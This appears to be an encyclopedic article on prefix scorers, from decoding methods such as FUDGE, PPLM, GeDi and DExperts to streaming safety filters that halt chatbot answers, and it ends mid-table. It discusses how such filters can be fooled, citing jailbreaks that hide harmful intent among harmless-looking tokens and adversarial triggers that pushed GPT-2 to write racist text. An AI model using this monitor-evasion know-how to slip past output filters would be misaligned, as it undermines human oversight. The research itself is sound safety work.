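# Prefix scorers in controlled text generation and the streaming safety filters that followed them

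## Scoring text before it is finished

A prefix scorer is a model that reads an unfinished text and scores it for some property, such as whether it is insulting, formal or on topic. Usually the score is a prediction about the finished text. From about 2017, researchers attached such scorers to language models to steer the output, word by word, towards text they wanted. Since 2025, developers of safety filters have used similar scores to monitor a chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it and cut the answer off if the score climbs too high. Both uses rely on being able to tell enough about a text from its first part to act on it.

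### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, which is called the prefix. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the prefix, and runs the model again. After "The soup was", for example, a model might give "delicious" a probability of 0.2, "cold" 0.1, and most other tokens almost zero. In ordinary generation, the model never goes back to change a token.

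The probability of a whole text X, made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of these steps:

P(X) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given the text before it. No factor estimates whether the finished text will be an insult, though the model may compute something similar internally.

A classifier can provide that estimate explicitly. Classifiers usually read a finished text and return a number. Perspective, a widely used tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates how likely a comment is to be toxic, which its makers define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. A classifier given a prefix instead of a finished comment becomes a prefix scorer, though perhaps a poor one. The system then has two models, a base model that writes and a scorer that rates what the base model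 has written. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms "base model" and "prefix scorer" for an arrangement in which the base model stays frozen and all the control comes from the scorer.

### Three questions about a prefix

A score assigned to a prefix may indicate whether the text has already broken a rule, whether the finished text will break it, or which next token would make a violation more likely.

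Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, explain their safety filter with the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". Suppose one text continues "apply for a licence, the demolition engineer told the class, and that takes a year", and another continues with materials and quantities. The two texts are identical up to the word "must", so a scorer whose only input is the text so far has to give them the same score at that point.

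This prefix breaks no rule, because someone who stopped reading at "must" would have learned nothing about bombs. As Kavumba and colleagues point out, a detector trained to find the point where a text becomes unsafe may well pass it. That would be the correct result for the task the detector was trained on.

Only one of the two endings breaks the rule, so whether the finished text will break it is not yet settled. A scorer can at best give an average over the likely continuations, and Kavumba and colleagues want a high one for this opening. The average also depends on which writer, or mixture of writers, is assumed to continue the text. A base model that usually refuses such requests will mostly produce harmless endings, while a model without that training may not.

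A prefix scorer can compare candidates for the next token by appending each one to the prefix and predicting how the text will end. For example, "apply" makes a harmful ending less likely, while "mix" makes it more likely.

A harmless opening can lead to either toxic or non-toxic text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had five language models continue each first half 25 times. They counted a text as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or above. Among the non-toxic openings, 48 per cent led OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to produce at least one toxic continuation, as did 50 per cent for the much larger GPT-3. A single toxic continuation out of 25 was enough for an opening to be counted, so these figures do not mean that half of all continuations were toxic. For an opening that led to toxic text once in 25 tries, the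 right forecast is about 4 per cent. Some of the openings that led every model to produce highly toxic text were harmless fragments that ended just after an opening quotation mark or in the middle of a stock phrase such as "full of".

Predictions made near the start of a text should be tentative. Kavumba and colleagues warn against giving every prefix the label of its full text, because "I" or "The" would then be labeled unsafe whenever a harmful answer began with it.

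A prefix can also look bad when the finished text is fine. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors. In one set, the writer quotes a hateful statement, such as that some group "are scum", and then calls such statements deeply hurtful. A prefix that ends at "scum" contains the abuse without the rebuke. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to what chatbots write, in which a filter may stop an answer at "how to overdose" when the passage is about preventing overdoses. Stopping an answer that would have ended harmlessly is called a false halt.

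Scorers also make such errors on complete text. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, Perspective scored whole sentences and correctly judged only 15.6 per cent of those that quoted hate speech to denounce it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to a failure to distinguish using words from mentioning them: a sentence calling a vaccine dangerous and a sentence objecting to that claim contain the same phrase. In the paper's test, Perspective's toxicity score marked 20 per cent of replies to hate speech as hateful, while GPT-4, which is better at interpreting text, marked about 9 per cent. A prefix scorer that misjudges a fragment may therefore lack the rest of the text or be bad at judging text in general, and an error rate on fragments alone does not distinguish the two causes.

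### Rules that need no forecast

Some rules can be enforced without predicting how the text will continue. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) distinguishes these rules in a footnote about poetry and calls them prefix-checkable, meaning that a violation is visible as soon as it occurs. For example, a program can keep to a fixed metre and rhyme by rejecting any word that immediately breaks them. In Shakespeare's line "So long lives this and this gives life to thee", the beat calls for a stressed syllable after "and". "This" fits, but the program can reject "because", which starts with an unstressed syllable, without knowing how the line will end. Topic and formality, which Yang and Klein also tried to control, can't be checked this way. Hardly any single word stops a paragraph from being about space travel, and a formal opening can give way to slang three sentences later.

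Computer security has had a theory of such rules since 2000, when Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* examined what a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a running program and terminate it. In one example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and stop the program if it then tries to send a message.

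Such a monitor cannot base a decision on what the program would have done later. If a partial run is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop it, even if the full run would have been acceptable, because the program might end there. The quoted insult is an example. A designer can enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one, but the monitor then also stops acceptable runs, and the strictest rule forbids every run. Schneider observed that information about the future would make a monitor more powerful, but left open how much. A scorer that forecasts the ending provides a guess at that information.

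For toxic language, the obvious rule that can be checked on unfinished text is a list of banned words. Gehman and colleagues tested one on GPT-2 by setting the probability of every listed word to zero. The share of non-toxic openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48 per cent to 43 per cent. Most of the toxicity remained even when the rule was perfectly enforced, because toxic text can be written in ordinary words.

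Even with a simple word list, later text can change whether a rule matches. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, considers a rule against the whole word "cat". The rule matches a prefix that ends in "cat", but no longer matches if the next letter is an "s". Frost's monitor checks only the text it has so far and holds back the piece that completes a match, because sent text cannot be recalled. It does not forecast later text or interpret context.

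Whether a scorer can check a rule about slurs from a prefix depends on how the rule is worded. It can check "Never print this string", though it may have to wait for the last letter, but it can't reliably check "Never use this word to demean someone". Röttger and colleagues' test cases include slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group and harmless homonyms, as in a "queer feeling" of being watched. The next word often clears up a homonym, but a quoted slur may stay ambiguous until the end of the sentence or later.

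A threat takes longer to appear. "I am going to shoot" may begin a threat against a person or a sentence about photographing a wedding. Once the object of the verb appears, a good classifier can catch the threat within a word or so. Perspective recognised all 133 direct threats in HateCheck. A rule against threatening words is therefore close to prefix-checkable, but a rule that allows threats in novels and court reports raises the same difficulty as the quoted slur. Which threats count also depends on the filter's purpose. Röttger and colleagues label "I will hurt you" as non-hateful because it doesn't target anyone for belonging to a protected group, but a toxicity filter should presumably still flag it.

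Dangerous instructions are hard to catch in time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) locates the danger in detailed, correct and specific information, as opposed to general knowledge. Harm of this kind builds up over many tokens, and there may be no single token at which a chemistry lesson becomes a recipe. In one respect instructions suit a monitor better than slurs do, because a closing warning does not undo a recipe the way a later sentence can redeem a quoted slur. But by the time the text is plainly dangerous, the reader has much of the information the rule was meant to withhold. A forecast is therefore most useful here, but it is also hard to make. Wang and colleagues note that jailbreaks, prompts built to get round a model's safeguards, often hide the harmful intent among harmless-looking tokens, so a filter without the full context misses real harm as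 well as stopping harmless text.

### Steering and halting

Steering means changing the next token's probabilities so that the text turns out as the system's designers want. The base model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The scorer rates the prefix with each of the leading candidates added, and the program lowers the probability of candidates that the scorer rates poorly, raises that of the others, and then samples a token. In an example from Mudgal and colleagues, the text is about whether a paper will get accepted, and the scorer favours positive sentiment. Likely words that point towards bad news become less probable and encouraging ones more probable, but the text continues in either case.

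Halting does not change the base model's token probabilities. The scorer evaluates each new token together with its prefix, and the program cuts off the output when the score crosses a threshold. In Wang and colleagues' definition, every token receives a verdict, safe or unsafe, and an action, continue or block. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third verdict, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ.

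Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how halting works in a deployed product. When a classifier intervenes, the response ends midway with the stop reason "refusal". The developer must then remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the conversation, before continuing. Anthropic lists these refusals separately from those Claude writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text.

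Waiting for the answer to finish avoids judging fragments, but the user then either sees nothing until the check is done or reads unsafe text before it is. *SentGuard* (2026) adds that the base model wastes computation on an answer that should have ended earlier. It proposes checking each sentence, which gives the classifier more context than checking each token and still lets it act before the answer ends.

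Halting requires a scorer's estimates to be accurate, while steering only requires them to be in the right proportion across candidates. Suppose a scorer reports half the true chance of a harmless ending for every candidate. A program that steers by multiplying each token's probability by its score is unaffected, because it rescales the results to add up to one, which cancels the error. But a filter that halts whenever the reported chance drops below a fixed threshold will stop answers that were fine.

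Mistakes in steering and halting also have different consequences. A bad steering step yields an odd word, and later steps may repair it. A false halt ends the answer, and a late one comes after the harmful text has reached the user. But halting needs only the text, while steering needs the base model's probabilities, which a company may not give to outsiders.

Halting filters still closely resemble the earlier steering methods. In 2021, Yang and Klein's FUDGE predicted from a prefix how the finished text would turn out, in order to steer it, and in 2025 Sharma and colleagues used a prefix score to stop the output. The builders of halting filters may have taken the method from steering research, or they may have reached it on their own, since anyone who has to judge a text before it ends faces much the same problem. A second question is what the steering experiments had shown by then about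 how early in a text a scorer can judge it, and for which properties.

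## 2017 to 2020: early scorers of partial text and the first detoxification tests

Machine translation researchers were scoring unfinished text before toxicity became a target. They wanted to fix a weakness in beam search, the usual way to look for a good translation. Beam search keeps a handful of partial translations, extends each with likely next words, keeps the few that are most probable so far according to the translation model, and repeats. It can therefore drop a translation after three words because its opening is less probable, even if its ending would have been excellent, and it never goes back.

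### Predicting the end of a sentence

In *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), He, Lu and colleagues added a second network, called a value network, to a translation model. It reads the source sentence, the translation so far and one candidate for the next word, and predicts the BLEU score that the translation will get if the same translation model finishes it. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, on a scale up to 100. The program chooses words by both their probability and their predicted score. The idea and the name came from AlphaGo, the Go program, which rated moves partly by the predicted outcome of the game.

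The paper reports significant gains on several translation tasks. NIPS (2017) accepted it and published the reviews of the draft, which are mixed. One reviewer expected to use the results. Another thought one plot showed translations improving as the predicted score got less weight, and pointed out that the underlying system was about five BLEU points behind the best entries in a public competition. A third asked why the network predicted the average score of the likely completions instead of the best achievable score.

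Earlier the same year, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, had described a more general version. Their scorer, Q, estimates some property of the finished output from a prefix, and the search ranks each candidate word y by

log P(y | source, prefix) + γ × Q(source, prefix + y)

where γ sets how much the forecast counts. To train Q, they took complete outputs, computed the property for each one, and taught Q to predict that number from every prefix of the output. This is final-label training: the first word gets the same label as the whole sentence. For translation they made the labels differently. They sampled one next word, let beam search finish the sentence, and used the BLEU score of the result. Such a trial continuation is called a rollout, and it ties the label to what the model would actually do from that point.

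One of the properties was length. In a chat task that required replies of exactly 20 words, Q predicted how many words were still to come. Given "come on pollyanna let's go", ordinary beam search produced "come on let's go" and then repeated "go" to the end, because it had picked an opening suited to a short reply. With the length forecast, it produced a full, if odd, sentence about going to someone's house and coming back with ice cream.

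Another experiment addressed dull replies. "I don't know" is a probable answer to almost anything, so Li and colleagues favoured replies from which one could guess what the other person had said. A program can only compute that properly once the reply is complete. The usual workaround was to generate several whole replies and rerank them, but by then the interesting candidates had often dropped out of the search, leaving variants of one dull sentence. Scoring prefixes kept more of them in the search. It raised BLEU from 1.72 with reranking to 1.87, with a larger gain for long replies (1.52 against 1.34) than for short ones (2.13 against 2.10). But plain beam search scored 1.58 on the long replies, higher than either method. BLEU is a poor measure of open conversation, where a good reply may share no words with the recorded one, so these scores are weak evidence either way.

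In translation, where BLEU is more meaningful, the forecast added 0.4 points to a strong model (27.9 to 28.3) and 0.8 to a weak one. These gains are small for a method that needs a second network, and the idea does not seem to have caught on in translation. *Neural Machine Translation with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes the leading system at the time as using only a network that predicts words. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021) suggests a reason. Forecasting the BLEU score of a partial translation more or less requires the reference translation, and finding a good translation was the original problem. A "cheating" value network with access to the missing information did well, but without that access the task was harder than predicting words. Toxicity should be easier to forecast in this respect, because whether a sentence is an insult does not depend on a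 hidden reference text.

### Four critics for one writer

In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018) used prefix scorers on novels and hotel reviews. Their system read five sentences and wrote the next five. The base model repeated itself and drifted into generic text, so they trained four scorers to counter these faults: one each for repetition, relevance, word choice, and sentences that contradict or merely restate earlier ones.

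Three of the four scorers were trained on prefixes. The relevance scorer, for example, learned to distinguish beginnings of the true continuation from equally long beginnings of continuations from elsewhere in the corpus. Each prefix took its label from the full continuation it came from, but the scorer was still trained on the kind of partial text it would later score.

During the search, the program kept ten partial texts and extended each with its ten most likely next words. The scorers rated all 100 resulting texts from scratch, and the program added their weighted scores to the base model's log-probability. It then randomly drew ten of the 100, favouring those with high scores, and moved on to the next word.

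The contradiction scorer differed in scoring only complete sentences, because the end of a sentence can reverse its relation to an earlier one. After "Our hotel had no pool", the words "We swam in the pool" look like a contradiction until the sentence continues "of the hotel next door". Holtzman and colleagues carried the last score forward until the next full stop. SentGuard, a 2026 safety filter, also checks answers sentence by sentence.

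In comparisons on novels, human judges preferred the combined system 47 per cent of the time and its base model 32 per cent. Results on hotel reviews were similar. On a scale from −2 to 2, the combined system's advantage on repetition was 0.48 for novels and 0.23 for reviews. On contradiction it was 0.18 and −0.02. The system improved more on repetition, which is visible in a prefix as soon as it occurs. This fits the idea of prefix-checkable rules, although the contradiction scorer may simply have been a worse classifier.

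### Weighted decoding

All of these systems add a score to the log-probability of each candidate word. In the simplest form, called weighted decoding, the score is a property of the word itself, such as its rarity, so the program can look it up in a table. If the scorer is a neural network that reads the whole prefix, the program has to append each candidate and run the scorer on every result. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so scoring them all would take 50,000 runs for one step, or a million for a 20-token text. A shortlist, such as the 100 candidates used by Holtzman and colleagues, makes this practical, but a token that isn't on the shortlist can't be chosen, however well the scorer would have rated it.

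*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tested the word-level form on a chatbot, rewarding rare words to make its replies more specific. When told that its partner was studying law, the unsteered chatbot answered that this sounded like a lot of fun. With a moderate weight on rare words, it also asked how long the partner had been studying. At a higher weight it replied "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at an even higher weight it produced strings of rare words in no particular language.

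Weighted decoding controlled questions poorly when it scored single words. Rewarding words like "who" and "how" led to replies such as "Who? When? How?", and penalising them suppressed harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit". Retraining the chatbot with the desired share of questions as an extra input worked much better, and could vary the share from 1 to 98 per cent. But See and colleagues found weighted decoding very good at stopping the chatbot from repeating itself, where retraining had failed for lack of examples. Reducing repetition brought the chatbot close to human ratings on every measure except seeming human. A program can check the text so far for repeated phrases, but it can't check in the same way whether an unfinished sentence will be a question.

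In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) tried a better scorer on sentiment, a property of that second kind, as a baseline for their own method. They multiplied GPT-2's probability for each next token by a classifier's probability that the text, with that token added, had the requested sentiment, positive or negative. Human judges found that sentiment in 18.9 per cent of the results, compared with 19.3 per cent without any steering.

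The classifier could recognise sentiment in a finished passage, even though it gave no useful guidance on the next token. When Dathathri and colleagues let GPT-2 write ten passages freely and had the same classifier pick one, the share with the right sentiment rose to 41.5 per cent. The classifier probably failed on next tokens because it had learned from labelled sentences of film reviews and treated each fragment as if it were complete. By Bayes' rule, the multiplication is correct if the classifier estimates the chance that the text *will turn out* positive. "The chicken was" is neither positive nor negative as it stands, so a classifier that scores only the fragment can't guide the choice of the next token. However, ten passages also offer far more variety than a choice of next tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the classifier's training as the cause.

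### PPLM: changing the model's memory of the text

Dathathri and colleagues' own method, PPLM, also uses a small classifier, but uses it to change the language model's internal state. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that stores a set of numbers for every token it has read. These numbers are its only record of the earlier text when it computes the next token. PPLM edits them and leaves the text and the model's parameters unchanged.

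For each token, the program first runs GPT-2 as usual. The classifier, a single layer with about a thousand parameters, takes the average of GPT-2's internal representations of the text, including a provisional next token, and returns the probability of the wanted property. The program then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored numbers would raise this probability fastest. It moves the numbers slightly in that direction, usually three to ten times. Finally, GPT-2 recomputes the next-token probabilities from the edited numbers, and the program samples a token.

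If H stands for the stored numbers, ΔH for the edit and a for the property, each small move is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log P(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size, and dividing by a power γ of the gradient's length ‖g‖ keeps the steps similar in size. This γ is unrelated to the one in Li and colleagues' formula. For detoxification, the classifier recognises toxic text, and the program steps in the opposite direction, away from text the classifier would label toxic.

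On its own, this procedure would soon produce nonsense that the classifier scores highly. The program therefore also penalises edits that shift GPT-2's predictions far from the original ones, and it samples from a mixture of the edited and original probabilities. Even so, GPT-2 wrote the word "experiment" repeatedly when the topic was science and the step size was ten times the usual one. The chatbot built by See and colleagues had failed in much the same way.

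With the gradient, PPLM doesn't need to try every candidate token, because one backward pass shifts the probabilities of all tokens together. *Trainable Greedy Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) had already steered a trained translation model by manipulating its hidden state. PPLM is also short-sighted for a prefix scorer, because it doesn't estimate how the passage will end. Its classifier was trained on whole texts, but Dathathri and colleagues apply it only to the text up to the next token, which they call a greedy approach.

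For sentiment, editing the record raised the share of suitable passages from 19.3 to 39.6 per cent, about as much as letting the classifier pick from ten unsteered passages. Editing lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, whereas fluency with picking was 3.65. Doing both raised the share of suitable passages to 73.7 per cent. For topics, picking raised the share of passages on the requested topic only from 11.1 to 15.8 per cent, presumably because GPT-2 seldom wrote about subjects such as the military or religion, which left little to pick from. Editing raised it to 46.9 per cent. Steering was therefore most useful where the base model would rarely have produced the wanted text by itself.

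In a small toxicity experiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective. Their prompts were either the name of a group ("Asians", "Jews" or "Blacks") or an adversarial trigger, a string that a program had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Four volunteers then labelled the continuations as toxic or not.

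| Prompt | Toxic without steering | Toxic with PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial triggers | 63.6% | 4.6% |
| "Asians" | 10% | 6% |
| "Jews" | 12% | 4% |
| "Blacks" | 8% | 10% |

The drop for the triggers is large and statistically significant. It is hard to know how much of it comes from the classifier's ability to detect toxicity, because a string tuned to exploit GPT-2's exact internal state might lose its effect when anything disturbs that state. The results for the group names, which are closer to ordinary use, are less clear. Two rates fell and one rose, from a low starting point. Three prompts are too few to show whether steering made GPT-2 less toxic in general.

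### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues provided a much larger test in 2020 with their 100,000 half-sentences, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because toxic sentences are rare on those pages, they scored sentences with Perspective, divided the scale from 0 to 1 into four equal bands, and drew 25,000 sentences from each. After they cut the sentences in half, about 22,000 of the openings were toxic and 77,000 were not.

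This way of choosing sentences made harmless openings with toxic endings far more common in the collection than on the web, because a toxic sentence with a harmless first half usually has its toxicity in the second. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, attributes the relatively high toxicity of human continuations of mild openings to this sampling. In Gehman and colleagues' data, the toxicity of the two halves was even slightly anti-correlated (r = −0.08). Because of the sampling, that figure doesn't show that openings are generally uninformative about endings.

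Gehman and colleagues limited each of the 25 continuations to 20 tokens and summarized the Perspective scores in two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all openings. Toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

Both measures depend heavily on the number of tries. An opening that leads to toxic text 2.7 per cent of the time has about an even chance of doing so at least once in 25 tries, because 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on harmless openings and 0.75 on toxic ones, and GPT-3's figures were almost identical. Neither model had the later training that teaches chatbots to refuse or to be polite. The pattern persisted for a while. *GLaM* reports that the toxicity of its model's text closely followed the prompt's, but that some toxic continuations were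 still very likely after mild prompts.

Perspective's ratings were imperfect. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 80 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for human-written documents. Many of the continuations also stopped mid-sentence at the 20-token limit, so the benchmark often scored fragments rather than finished text and would have missed a model that turned abusive in its third sentence.

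Gehman and colleagues then tried to detoxify GPT-2. One method changed the model itself by training it further on non-toxic web text. Another, a vocabulary shift, raised the probability of tokens associated with non-toxic text regardless of context, so it is a form of weighted decoding with one fixed score per token. They also tested PPLM and the ban on listed words. The table gives toxicity probability, with expected maximum toxicity in brackets.

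| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 48% (0.51) | 88% (0.75) |
| Word ban | 43% (0.48) | 81% (0.68) |
| Vocabulary shift | 39% (0.46) | 80% (0.70) |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% (0.37) | 59% (0.57) |
| PPLM | 17% (0.32) | 49% (0.52) |

The two methods that score words without context did little to reduce toxicity. PPLM, whose classifier takes in the whole prefix, has the lowest figures in the table, but it also had fewer chances to fail. It took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues tested it on only 10,000 openings, with 10 tries at each. With 10 tries, unsteered GPT-2's 48 per cent would fall to about 23 per cent if every harmless opening carried the same risk on each try, but would hardly fall if half the openings were very risky and the other half safe.

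PPLM's 17 per cent is below that whole range, so unless the 10,000 openings were unusually mild, the steering did reduce toxicity. It is unclear whether PPLM did better than further training, because the same calculation turns the 23 per cent for further training into a figure between 10 and 23 per cent, which could be higher or lower than PPLM's. The delay was clearer. PPLM took 70 times as long as normal to write text, which made it impractical for most uses, and GeDi's developers, who introduced their own steering method the same year, made a point of comparing its speed with PPLM's.

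## 2020 and 2021: GeDi and DExperts compare two language models at each word

PPLM and weighted decoding with a neural scorer both needed many runs of a network for every token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by using a second language model as the scorer. One run of a language model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so two runs are enough to score all 50,000 candidates.

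### Bayes' rule in two passes

The scorer in GeDi (short for "generative discriminator") is a small language model trained on texts that each start with a label. After the label "toxic", the model predicts the next token as if the text were toxic, and after "non-toxic", as if it were harmless.

Suppose the text so far is "You are a" and the model gave these three words the same probability under both labels. With the toxic label, the model gives "moron" a probability of 0.02 and "friend" 0.01. With the non-toxic label, it gives "moron" 0.0005 and "friend" 0.03. If the two kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "You are a friend" a 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75 chance of belonging to the non-toxic class. For "You are a moron", the chance is about 0.02.

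For a longer prefix, the program uses the probability of the whole prefix under each label, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(non-toxic | x₁ … xₜ) = P(x₁ … xₜ | non-toxic) / [P(x₁ … xₜ | non-toxic) + P(x₁ … xₜ | toxic)]

The program already has most of these factors from earlier steps. To extend the prefix by one token, it needs only two probabilities for that token, one for each label. One pass with each label gives these probabilities for the whole vocabulary. An ordinary classifier returns a single number per pass, so it would need a separate pass for each candidate token.

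GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token when steering GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT2-XL alone took 0.060 seconds and PPLM took 3.116, so GeDi was about 33 times as fast as PPLM and added 58 per cent to the time per token of ordinary generation. The increase is small because the scorer can be much smaller than the model it steers. The toxicity scorer that Krause and colleagues released is based on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, while GPT2-XL has about 1.5 billion.

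### Dividing by length

Differences between the two labels add up over a long text. If each token is on average 10 per cent more probable under the non-toxic label, then after 200 tokens the formula gives a non-toxic probability of practically 1, however weak the evidence from any single token. Krause and colleagues therefore divide by the length of the text. If D is the log-probability of the prefix under the non-toxic label minus its log-probability under the toxic one, the normalised score after t tokens is

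P(non-toxic | x₁ … xₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αD/t))

Here α is a scale that the model learns in training. Without normalisation, D itself would stand in place of αD/t.

A prefix with D = −2 is about seven times as probable under the toxic label as under the non-toxic one. Without normalisation, its non-toxic probability is 0.12. With normalisation and a scale of 1, it is 0.38 if the prefix is 4 tokens long and 0.49 if it is 40 tokens long. The evidence is the same, but the longer prefix scores close to 0.5, the value for no evidence. A larger learned scale would move both normalised scores further from 0.5, but the longer prefix would still score closer to it.

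Brief toxicity in a long text is therefore diluted. If an insult is followed by 36 neutral tokens, equally probable under both labels, the unnormalised score does not change, but the normalised score moves back toward the middle. This works well for judging the general tone of a comment but poorly for a safety filter, because one slur or threat is usually enough to break a rule, whatever surrounds it. With the scale at 1, a filter that stopped any text scoring below 0.4 would stop the 4-token prefix and pass the 40-token one.

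### Training on whole texts

The training combines two losses, or measures of error that the model learns to reduce:

loss = λ × generative loss + (1 − λ) × discriminative loss

The generative loss is the usual language-model loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token given the correct label. Training on this loss alone does little to separate the classes sharply, because most words in a toxic comment could also appear in a polite one. The discriminative loss measures the gap between the true label and the class probability computed with Bayes' rule. λ sets the relative weight of the two losses.

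Krause and colleagues compute the discriminative loss on complete training texts, although GeDi later uses the score on prefixes. This loss gives the model direct feedback on its class probability only after the last token of a comment, and the learned scale α is also fitted to full-length texts. This part of the training therefore doesn't ensure that a score of 0.38 after four tokens means a 38 per cent chance of a harmless ending. The generative loss, however, applies at every token, so the model still learns which words favour which class at each point.

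Because of this mismatch, the scorer could not confidently classify unfinished text as non-toxic, and the steered samples ended early. An unfinished comment can still become toxic, so this caution is reasonable in a forecast. In steering, however, it probably made the token that ends the text score better than most words that would continue it. Krause and colleagues corrected the problem by adding a bias towards the non-toxic class.

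### Turning the score into a choice of token

The program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the class probability raised to a power ω:

P(next token) ∝ P_base(next token) × P(non-toxic | prefix + next token)^ω

The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to one. With ω = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule again. Krause and colleagues used ω = 30, which greatly amplifies small differences in score. A candidate that scores 0.9 gains a factor of 1.125 over one that scores 0.8 when ω is 1, and about 34 when ω is 30.

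The exponent only partly makes up for the division by length, so the same word in the same kind of context is steered much less late in a text than early on. Suppose the prefix is neutral so far, one candidate is also neutral, and another would bring D to −2. With a scale of 1, the toxic-leaning candidate loses more than 99.9 per cent of its probability relative to the neutral one if it would be the fourth token, but only about half if it would be the fortieth.

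A filter then keeps every token whose class probability is above 0.8. If these tokens hold less than 20 per cent of the total probability, it adds the tokens with the next highest class probabilities until the kept tokens hold at least 20 per cent. It removes the rest. The 0.8 cut-off is absolute, like the threshold of a halting filter, so no token would pass it if the scorer halved every class probability. With a scale of 1, the D a prefix needs to score 0.8 rises with its length, from about 5.5 after 4 tokens to about 55 after 40.

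In the detoxification test, human judges rated 100 samples from each model for toxicity, where 1 means not toxic. GPT2-XL averaged 1.45. GeDi lowered the average to 1.17 when its scorer was trained with the mixed loss, and to 1.13 when it was trained with the generative loss alone. The judges also rated linguistic quality, where higher is better, and the samples averaged 3.44 with the mixed loss and 3.25 with the generative loss alone.

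GeDi thus removed roughly two thirds of the toxicity above the minimum rating. The gap between 1.17 and 1.13 is too small to mean much with 100 samples, but it is no evidence that training the scorer as a classifier made the text less toxic. If that training helped, it improved the text's quality. An average close to 1 also doesn't reveal the rare, very toxic samples that matter most for safety, so a test based on the worst of many attempts is a useful complement.

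### DExperts: subtracting one model from another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, ran such a test and proposed a simpler way to use two extra language models. One, the expert, is trained on text of the wanted kind, and the other, the anti-expert, on text of the unwanted kind. The method never calculates a class probability. It works on logits, the raw scores that a language model computes for all tokens before converting them into probabilities. At each step the program adds the difference between the two models' logits to those of the base model:

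new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The α here sets the strength of the steering and has nothing to do with GeDi's scale. In terms of probabilities, the same rule is

P(next token) ∝ P_base(next token) × [P_expert(next token) / P_anti-expert(next token)]^α

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and the anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word. Neither word is toxic, but "her" makes a violent sentence more likely. If the expert gave "her" a probability of 0.1 and the anti-expert 0.2, the ratio would be one half. Liu and colleagues set α to 2, so the program would square that ratio and multiply the base model's probability for "her" by one quarter before rescaling.

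The program first keeps only the base model's most probable tokens, which together hold 90 per cent of its probability, and discards the rest. This prevents the two extra models, which were trained on a narrower range of text, from introducing a word that makes no sense in context. It also limits the steering to continuations that are already plausible under the base model.

For detoxification, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half the human raters had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no rater had marked as toxic. Because both models learn from the same kind of comment, the features those comments share largely cancel in the subtraction, leaving mostly the difference in toxicity. The expert therefore does not have to be free of bias or even particularly polite.

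### The comparison on RealToxicityPrompts

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 of the non-toxic openings in Gehman and colleagues' benchmark. They kept the benchmark's 25 continuations per opening and its two measures of toxicity, but ran PPLM on only 1,000 openings because it was so slow.

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the larger GPT2-XL, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. The diversity columns show the number of distinct single words, word pairs and word triples in the continuations, relative to their length.

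| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct pairs | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 52.0% | 0.53 | 25.5 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 0.52 | 32.6 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 0.49 | 40.6 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 0.43 | 31.2 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
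| GeDi | 21.7% | 0.36 | 60.0 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
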